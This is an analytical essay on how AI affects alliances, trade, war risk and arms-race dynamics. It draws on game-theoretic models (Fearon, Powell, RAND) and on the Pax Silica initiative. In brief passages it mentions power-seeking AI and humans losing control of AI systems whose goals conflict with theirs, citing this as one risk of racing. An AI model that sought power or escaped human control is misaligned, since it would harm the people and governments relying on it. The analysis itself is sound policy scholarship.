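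The visible effect on trade so far comes from building AI rather than using it. The volume of world goods trade was 4.9% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. The WTO's *AI goods and frontloading lift world trade in 2025* (2025) credits AI goods and frontloading, which is when importers buy early to avoid tariffs.

AI could also replace imports. The Philippines has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, and it earns a large part of its export income from call centres and office work, mostly for American companies. If AI can do that work for less, those companies will stop buying it from the Philippines. Robots might also replace imports from factories that firms moved abroad to save on wages. Rich allies that make chips, machinery or electrical equipment would probably do better, at least while data centre construction continues. World trade could therefore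 grow by a third while trade between some allies shrank.

New trade in chips and models could make up for some of these losses, but it is more one-sided. If the United States stopped selling AI services to a small ally, American companies would lose a few customers, while the ally might lose software that its hospitals and ministries use every day. In Jackson and Nei's model, each side stays peaceful and allied because it has something to lose, so trade that matters to only one side would not restrain the other.

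### Trade as a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, since a bank or a buyer gains most by connecting where everyone else is connected. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or cut others off from it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

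Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American pressure, the EU required SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

AI has hubs of both kinds. A company that runs a model for foreign customers can see what they ask it, and few firms can make the chips. But a government can use a hub only if it has the laws and agencies to direct the companies there, and even then it may hesitate to damage its own exporters. When a government does use a chokepoint, other states look for a way around it. In 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare-earth metals, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production. Other governments responded by investing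 in mines and refineries outside China.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that whether this kind of dependence leads to war depends on how much trade the dependent state expects in the future. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to be cut off may decide to fight while it still can, perhaps to seize what it used to buy. Copeland set out this *trade-expectations theory* in 1996 and expanded it in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015).

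Japan in 1941 is the most often cited case. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets that July and in effect cut off the oil. Japan attacked in December and then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The case is an imperfect test, though, because the United States was responding to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina, and Japan had already been at war in China for four years.

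Copeland's idea applies to the example of the three equal states, where each attacker would gain 1.5 and lose trade worth 2. If a government sees a 50% chance that the trade will continue, the trade is worth only 1 to it, so it would gain by attacking. This holds whenever it puts the chance below 75%. Similarly, a 37% increase in trade would deter an attacker no more than before if confidence that the trade would last fell from 100% to 73%. AI could therefore increase trade and still weaken its pacifying effect if it also gave governments more ways or reasons to cut each other off.

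### What binds the members of Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the largest attempt so far to organise friendly states around the AI supply chain. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. In June 2026 the European Commission announced that the EU had joined (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF.

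The commitments in the *Pax Silica Declaration* are mild. The signatories "declare our shared vision", "encourage efforts" and "intend to" strengthen cooperation. The most valuable line for a smaller member is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text has no monitoring, penalties or procedure for leaving. A government could refuse to sell chips to another member, or sell them freely to China, without breaking any definite obligation.

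On 15 November 2026 ten governments went a little further and signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a plan for five working groups and a common framework for identifying technologies and infrastructure that need protection, such as ports and data networks. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, although TSMC is based in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands.

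It is also unclear how much money is behind the initiative. In March the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. It later invited bids of up to $50 million to build an AI system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or whether anyone had won the cargo contract.

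Membership shrinks as the commitments become more specific. Thirty-five countries signed a general statement on AI opportunities, 25 signed the main declaration and ten signed in San Francisco, though the choice of whom to invite may explain part of this. The model of Stone and colleagues would suggest a small group with demanding rules for a state with such a large lead in compute. That does not quite match what the United States has so far, which is a large group with hardly any rules and a smaller one that may develop some. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics also call the initiative unfocused and too centred on the United States, and object to the absence of Canada and Mexico.

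The members stay together mostly because of what each hopes to get. Gulf states want advanced chips, India wants investment and technology, and the United States wants its partners to buy American systems and keep sensitive technology away from China. This exchange could be enough for a self-enforcing agreement while the benefits last, and it also gives the United States leverage over the others. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe, despite having ASML, has less bargaining power than it might because it lacks a unified semiconductor policy.

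When India signed on to the initiative in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of it, rejected "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, 2026). The signatories also say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies". The Americans mainly have China in mind, but a European or Indian minister could raise the same concern about American chips and models. By Copeland's theory, partners will judge the promise of access by what the United States does. The directive that cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models came the same month the EU signed.

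The effect on China's expectations is clearer. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. A state that depends on foreign chips and expects to lose them is the kind Copeland worries about. China has alternatives to fighting, since it makes some chips itself, smugglers bring in others, and the chips it already has will keep working when sales end. But American rules already restrict what TSMC may make for Chinese AI companies, so China would lose less if a war over Taiwan shut TSMC's factories, and this weakens one reason for peace.

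### China's draft controls and the dispute over copying

China responded with a proposal for export rules of its own on 16 October 2026, when its commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

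These controls would not create much of a chokepoint at first, because anyone can keep using the Chinese open-weight models they have already downloaded, and American companies sell stronger ones. The controls may affect expectations more. Some governments see Chinese open-weight models as insurance against losing access to American ones, and they now have to consider that a future version might need a licence from Beijing. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and this requirement lasts until the final list takes effect.

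If China kept its best models at home and sold only online access to them, foreign users would depend on China as they now depend on the United States. The exemption for online use would make this easy.

American companies have the opposite problem, because online access can give away too much. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing the stronger model's files. The method is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building a competitor in their terms of service.

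In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026), but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

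Even if the lower estimate is right, models will be harder to use as a chokepoint. An American company earns money abroad by having its model answer questions, and a rival could use any of those answers as training data. The company can check customers' identities, limit how much they use the model or hide the model's reasoning, but honest customers in allied countries would face the same restrictions and get a less useful product. A government that wants to protect the chokepoint therefore has to give up some of the trade that might keep its allies close.

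If foreign companies successfully copied American AI models, the United States would have less power to threaten its allies and less to offer them, because they could get nearly the same thing elsewhere. Hardware is much harder to copy. A chipmaker can run ASML's machines for years without learning how to build one, and a company that has distilled a model still needs chips to run it.

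## What happens to agreements when AI shifts power quickly?

In the repeated games above, the payoffs stay the same from year to year, and a government keeps its promise because it will still need the other side later. If one government expects to become much stronger, it may stop needing the other. The other government can foresee this and may act first.

### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

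Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that because war is costly and risky, there is almost always some peaceful division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. He found essentially two reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree on one. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both. The second is a *commitment problem*, meaning that a state cannot bind itself now to a promise that it will later have the reason and the power to break.

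A small example with invented numbers shows how a commitment problem can cause a war. Two states share a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. One state is strong now but declining. If it goes to war this year, it has a 0.8 chance of winning and keeping both prizes, and it loses 0.2 from the fighting whatever the result. War is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to it.

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year its chance of winning a war drops to p, and fighting over the one remaining prize would lose it 0.1, so it could expect to get p − 0.1 from war. The rising state will then offer it only that much. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p − 0.1 to the declining state.

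| Chance of winning next year (p) | War now | Peace, at most | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (no decline) | 1.4 | 1.7 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | War |

When p is 0.3, the states fight even though both could do better. If war costs the rising state the same amounts, it can expect only 0.2 from a war this year. If the two agreed to split both prizes three to one, the declining state would get 1.5 and the rising state 0.5, which is more than either would get from a war. But next year the rising state could expect 0.6 from fighting, so it would not settle for its quarter of the prize. The declining state knows this, so it attacks now.

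The example assumes that the rising state dictates next year's terms. If the declining state could still bargain for everything beyond what the rising state would get from a war, it would receive 0.4 next year. War and peace would then be worth the same at p = 0.3, and below that even the best possible bargain would not prevent the war.

Better intelligence would not prevent it either, because neither state in the example is mistaken about anything. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) makes a related point about Britain in 1939. British leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and they grew more willing to fight as they learned more.

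### Why the speed of the shift matters more than the lead

Powell calculated how large a shift in power must be to cause a war between patient states that share a prize indefinitely. If c is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy, the declining state fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than c/(1 − c). If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the fall must exceed about 11 percentage points. If it destroys a fifth, the threshold is 25 points, and if it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough.

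This condition depends on how quickly relative power is shifting, not on who is ahead. A large but steady lead gives the weaker state no reason to hurry, because its chances will be no worse next year. A smaller lead that is growing quickly is more dangerous. The declining state could be China, if American AI companies pulled far ahead, or the United States, if China suddenly caught up.

A fast shift in power makes war more likely because the rising state has less time to make large concessions before it becomes strong. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the prize, both governments discount the future at 10% a year, and the declining state's chance of winning falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.3. War now would be worth 64% of the prize to the declining state. The rising state can concede everything until the fall is complete, but after that it will concede at most 44%. If the fall takes one year,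 the best peaceful deal is worth only about 50% on average, and war follows. If it takes five years, the deal is worth 67%, and peace can hold. Peace is possible only if the fall takes at least a little over four years.

An agreement can itself shift power. A state that lets its rival buy more advanced chips this year will face a stronger rival in next year's talks. Powell, building on another of Fearon's models, shows that this need not lead to war if each concession makes the recipient only a little stronger. The recipient keeps asking for slightly more, and the other side keeps agreeing. Bargaining can break down when one concession would make the recipient much stronger, as giving up a mountain pass might. Nobody knows whether conceding compute would have this effect. If a certain amount of compute were enough to train an AI that could automate AI research, a deal to share chips might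 hold until one side came close to that amount.

Allies are unlikely to go to war with each other over AI, but Powell's model also applies to milder actions. In its general form, "war" can be any step that secures a share before power shifts but involves some loss. The Dutch government has leverage today because of ASML's chip-making machines. If it expected AI to help American companies replace those machines within a few years, it would have reason to use that leverage now. It would also do better to ask for data centres on Dutch soil than for a promise of access to future models.

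### How fast is AI progress speeding up?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's causes, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. This argument holds only if AI can shift power quickly. The most obvious way it could do so is by speeding up AI research, which could let a company turn a lead of a few months into a large one.

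The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The size of the effect is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

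The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward in November, mainly because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. That miss is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to be cautious about the new forecasts.

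In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said humans remained involved even as AI took over some of the work. Then on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

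Both statements could be true. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could make a model much better without making the whole research process much faster. The companies may also simply differ. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace of progress that AI plausibly explains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.)

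A faster pace changes the balance between states only if one side speeds up more than the other. If American companies advanced at twice the old pace for a year while Chinese companies kept to the old one, the gap would grow by about a year of Chinese progress. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would grow by about five months. Copying would narrow the gap. If an American company soon built an AI that could replace its researchers, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method used to train it, and perhaps the model too. Such a theft would itself shift power suddenly in China's favour.

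### From a better model to a stronger army

Before a government can use a better AI model to win a war, it has to turn the model into weapons and trained forces. Fearon discusses this step in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An AI might find a brilliant way to make drone swarms work, but people would still have to set up factories, and the armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of decisions on which parts of an organisation disagree. Fearon therefore suspects that the largest military gains will go to the state that makes its defence industry much more efficient, which depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

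Procurement in peacetime can take more than a decade. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared the first squadron ready for combat in 2015. War shortens these delays. Ukraine had only a small drone industry in early 2022, and by 2024 it was making well over a million drones a year. Software is faster still, because a state that finds a new way into its rival's networks can use it the same day.

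AI is therefore likely to shift power first in cyber operations, and only over some years in conventional forces. In the example of steady decline, peace could hold when the fall took five years. The numbers are invented, but slow procurement may well be good for stability. A government that used AI to cut its procurement delays from ten years to two would become stronger, but it would also give its rivals more reason to act early.

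### Would nuclear weapons still protect a state that fell behind?

Fearon mainly argues that AGI would not allow a state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, however far behind the rival was. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker generally had to defeat a country's armed forces before it could destroy its cities. A nuclear state can destroy an attacker's cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade, and American superiority has not forced it to give up its nuclear weapons.

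To undermine nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time, and nobody could test the plan in advance. The rival could add decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack would probably disable those systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

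Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small bombs into the other country or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

This fits Powell's condition well. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what the two states were fighting over, so no shift in power would make it worth starting.

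Fearon makes a strong case against the prospect of deliberate conquest, but he concedes that AI could create lesser dangers. If AI made submarines easier to find, states would build more weapons and might adopt riskier ways of controlling them. AI-guided targeting could also help an attacker take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital. He gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, which improved targeting would make deadlier.

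This argument applies much less to most American allies than to the United States. Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons, but Germany, Japan and South Korea depend on an American promise of nuclear protection. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail even with a weaker army. An American president may accept less risk to defend Seoul than to defend Los Angeles. If AI gave a rival the advantage in conventional war, these allies would rely more on the nuclear promise, and some would probably consider building their own nuclear weapons. China has less of this problem because its one treaty ally, North Korea, already has nuclear weapons.

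### What leaders believe about AI

Even if Fearon is right, a government could still attack because its leaders disagree with him. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes this case in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He is most concerned about *preventive attack*, in which a state tries to stop or delay a rival's progress towards AGI. Whether a state attacks depends on what its leaders expect AGI to do, even if they are wrong. Leaders who believe they are about to lose everything may take a gamble that looks irrational from outside, as Japan's did in 1941.

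The attack might be much smaller than Japan's. Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them, and methods ranging from missile strikes to untraceable sabotage. Nuclear weapons do little to deter small attacks, because a threat to answer a computer virus with a nuclear strike is hard to believe. In Powell's terms, the c of a covert attack is close to zero, so even a modest expected loss of power might seem worth preventing. The formula fits only loosely, because sabotage usually delays a rival without settling anything.

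The record of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes is somewhat reassuring. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949. In the early 1960s it considered striking China's nuclear sites but did not. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq was busy fighting Iran. These few cases suggest that governments are more willing to attack when they expect to suffer little for it. Mueller adds that leaders rarely take large risks knowingly, and that China might not want to stop American research. It could let the Americans go first, then copy their work and try to use it better.

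In 2025 he also advised whichever country was ahead not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its military power. He doubted that the US government could do much to influence such claims, because companies have a strong incentive to impress investors. By November 2026 Anthropic was telling investors about a possible dramatic acceleration, and forecasters were predicting AI better than top experts within about a year. If Chinese planners believe such statements, they may act on them before anyone knows whether they are true.

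Some of the most exposed targets, such as TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's main site in the Netherlands, are on the territory of America's partners. Sabotage there could slow American AI with less risk of American retaliation than an attack in Texas. But partners might also make sabotage less likely. Mueller suggests that even an AI project that excluded China could reassure Beijing somewhat if American allies took part and seemed likely to restrain the United States.

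### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would first spy on the project, then disrupt it with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Since every state would know this, none would try. The proposal tries to get around the commitment problem by preventing the leap in power, so that no state has to trust another's promise about what it would do afterwards.

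Mueller points out how hard it would be for a country to keep its AI industry vulnerable enough for mutual deterrence to work. The American industry is huge, has a lot of spare capacity and belongs to many private companies. Nuclear deterrence did not require countries to choose to be vulnerable, because a few warheads do enormous damage and missile defence is very difficult. A government also cannot both protect its data centres from attack and leave them exposed to reassure its rivals.

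A threat to retaliate in kind might not deter the saboteur either, because a state that is losing the race may be willing to sacrifice its own AI projects if the leader loses better ones.

The threat also depends on knowing when a rival is making its bid. METR's researchers studied Anthropic for 11 weeks with the company's cooperation, and their estimates of its acceleration still ranged from almost nothing to nearly threefold. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, and could easily attack a company that was doing nothing unusual or miss the company behind the bid.

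Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would have a coalition of states that follow safety standards defined in advance threaten force only against extreme violations. Measures such as withholding chips would come first. This would reduce the guesswork, but only after states had agreed on the standards and on how to check compliance.

Deterrence by sabotage puts allies at risk of *entrapment*, or being drawn into another state's conflict. A country that hosted an American data centre could be attacked over a training run that its government knew nothing about. If the attack were an untraceable cyberattack, NATO members might disagree about whether it counted as an armed attack. An ally that feared American dominance could in principle threaten sabotage too, but it would be threatening the country that protects it.

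### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

In a later RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) assume that nobody can reliably prevent a breakthrough. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down. It is inspired by the Cold War, when the superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and so had less reason to fire first.

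In the two-year example, the strategy would keep a state's chance of winning from falling to 0.3 by limiting the drop to 0.6, so that the state can wait. The United States could start without knowing how close China was to AGI, and backup data centres would not threaten anyone. But the costs come early, and Mueller expects private companies to resist paying for spare capacity they do not think they need. The strategy would also fail if a rival's AI produced new weapons faster than the United States could counter them.

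Spare capacity could be located in allied countries, as Mueller suggests. Backup data centres in Canada or Japan would give those governments some bargaining power but would also be targets. Allies would need the new defences as well, and few could develop them alone. If the United States could withstand a Chinese breakthrough and its allies could not, China would have more reason to pressure the allies.

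## Why might states race to build AI that all of them fear?

A government can think advanced AI is dangerous and still hurry to build it, because it expects a rival to build it anyway. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race could end in defeat or war, as earlier arms races could, or in people losing control of AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

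Losing control of an advanced AI system would hurt every country, no matter which one built it, but the first country to build it would get most of the reward. Most models of AI races are designed to find when that reward outweighs the fear.

### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race using four quantities. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety, without knowing what the other will choose. One of them is certain to build AGI first, which is worth A to it, and the other gets B from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below 0.5. If at least one accelerates, both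 suffer a harm of c.

If one country accelerates and its rival does not, its chance of winning the race rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, where x is the rival's chance of winning. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of winning and B is the value of losing. If the gain is larger than c, the downside of accelerating, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to accelerate whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other's choice.

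Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain from speed is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows what a country can expect when the harm is 10 and when it is 30.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 14 |

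When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 each instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When c is 30, a country that accelerates alone falls from 60 to 46, so joint restraint is stable.

A race is also stable, however large c is. Once the rival has accelerated, the harm will happen anyway, and a country that holds back only lowers its chance of winning. With c at 30, its payoff would be 14 instead of 30. Greater danger therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. With c at 30, a country should hold back only if it is at least 53% confident that its rival will too. If c were 100, 16% would be enough.

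In this model, the faster country gains exactly what the slower one loses, and both bear the harm. Real governments may also want AGI sooner for other benefits, such as curing diseases, which would add to the temptation to race.

### When the rival can respond

Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p, in which case the countries collect a smaller return from ordinary AI progress. Under the grim trigger described earlier, a country that accelerates gets a one-round head start before its rival accelerates too.

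If the smaller returns are the same at either pace, restraint holds as long as the harm c is more than (1 − p) × 16. A harm of 10 is enough if the chance of AGI arriving in the round when one country accelerates is below 62.5%. So restraint can hold even with the numbers that produced a dilemma in a single round, if each side would notice a change of pace and react before the other reached AGI.

Returns earned before AGI arrives can undo this restraint. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary returns first. If accelerated development earns a country just 1 more per round than the baseline pace, restraint fails, although both countries would still be slightly better off if it held. Profits from selling each new model could keep a race going even if the final prize alone would not.

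Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out a lot. They assume, for example, that AGI is certain to arrive, that the two countries have the same payoffs, and that the harm is no larger when both accelerate than when one does. They also leave out the possibilities that a country might do better by letting its rival go first and copying the result, or that accidents caused by haste might provoke a public backlash that slows the faster country.

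The assumption that both countries agree about the danger may matter most. Suppose one government thinks c is 30 and the other thinks it is 10. The less worried government will accelerate whatever the other does. The more worried one can predict this, so it will accelerate too. Convincing only one government of the danger would therefore achieve little.

### When many states share the harm

The RAND model has only two countries, but its numbers also show why the problem is harder for a larger group. Suppose that each of twenty states would suffer a harm of 10 if any one of them accelerated. A state would still accelerate, because it would gain 16 and bear only its own harm of 10, even though the twenty together would suffer 200.

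The harm might also grow with each additional state that races. If every state that accelerates adds a harm of 10 for each of the twenty, each still gains a net 6 by accelerating, whatever the others do. When all of them accelerate, their head starts cancel out and each is left with a harm of 200. This is the same free-riding as in the twenty-state treaty, except that here a state that holds back lowers its chance of winning.

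Trust is harder in a large group too. With c at 30, each state needs to be 53% confident that *nobody* else will accelerate. If it has five rivals who decide independently, it needs about 88% confidence in each of them, and if it has nineteen, it needs 97%. (This supposes that the gain from speed stays at 16.)

Few states have a realistic chance of coming first, so most members of a loosely allied order would suffer the harm without being in the race. Suppose only two of the twenty states are racing. They have no more reason than before to count the losses of the other eighteen, which total 180. But those eighteen gain nothing from speed, so they have a clear interest in changing the racers' payoffs.

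The bystanders might not have to change the racers' payoffs much. With c at 10, accelerating alone leaves a racer only 6 better off, so any penalty above 6 would make joint restraint stable. The Netherlands could impose one by withholding chip-making machines, though its own industry would suffer. The bystanders could instead reward restraint. Paying each racer slightly more than 6 would cost the eighteen bystanders about 0.7 each, far less than the harm of 10 that each would avoid. But each would prefer the others to pay, and neither penalties nor rewards would work unless the bystanders could tell whether a racer had slowed down.

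Some allies might want their protector to accelerate. Suppose an ally would get 40 if the United States won and 20 if China did, and American acceleration would raise the chance of an American win from 50% to 70%. That higher chance would be worth 4 to the ally, much less than the harm of 10. But if an American win were worth over 50 more to the ally than a Chinese one, the ally would favour acceleration. An alliance could therefore split between members that mainly fear China and members that mainly fear the technology.

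### Which assumptions produce a race?

The first well-known formal model of an AI race was *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, each team chooses how careful to be, and more caution slows the team down. The fastest team wins, and its level of caution is the probability that no disaster follows. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

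Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 on a scale where full caution sets a team back by 1. The leader's caution is limited to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams, because beyond that the other team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. If the teams are complete enemies (e = 1), the leader's caution is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the leader's caution rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

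The bleak result depends heavily on giving disaster a value of 0, because complete enemies then regard it as no worse than losing. If disaster were worth −4 instead, the leader in this example could be fully cautious even against a complete enemy, because the team behind would no longer want to take more risk to overtake it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar change and concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In its model, a leading state and a lagging state each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, and the catastrophe can be worse than defeat.

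In the RAND example, where coming first is worth 100, a 15% risk of catastrophe would make joint restraint stable if the harm to each country exceeded about 107. A government that believed in a 15% risk of human extinction would surely rate the harm far higher. If governments believed the risk was only 0.1%, they would have to rate the harm above 16,000 for joint restraint to be stable.

Roussel and colleagues find that if both states consider catastrophe bad enough, each will pause even if the other races. This cannot happen in the RAND model, where a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If they consider it less serious, both race, especially if they are nearly level. In some cases between these, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In others, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance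 of catching up.

Their evidence that fear of AI is growing comes largely from open letters and opinion polls. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and in a later poll 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. But governments decide whether to race, and they may not share this fear. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which in the RAND model amounts to a very large A − B. Roussel and colleagues also accept that a moratorium could be in every state's interest and still fail for practical reasons, such as the lack of a way to verify it.

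The case for racing is also weaker if winning would bring less of an advantage than states expect. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate all others. Rivals could steal or copy the winner's models, or sabotage its data centres. If AI improved itself very quickly, the winner might lose control of it and so have no advantage.

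If the loser in the RAND example could expect 60 instead of 20, the gain from speed would fall from 16 to 8, and joint restraint would be stable even with a harm of 10. A leading state could in principle raise the loser's payoff by promising to share the benefits. But this promise is subject to the commitment problem, because the winner might no longer need to keep it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing can be self-fulfilling, because a country that speeds up gives its rivals a reason to do the same. They wrote in 2025 that no true race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems. In October 2026, writing with Rendall, they still thought China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American push to get there first could prompt China to start racing.

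Other models give states or companies more options. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Unlike in Abraham and colleagues' model, playing the game repeatedly makes the rivalry worse. Adding powerful new weapons also makes it worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

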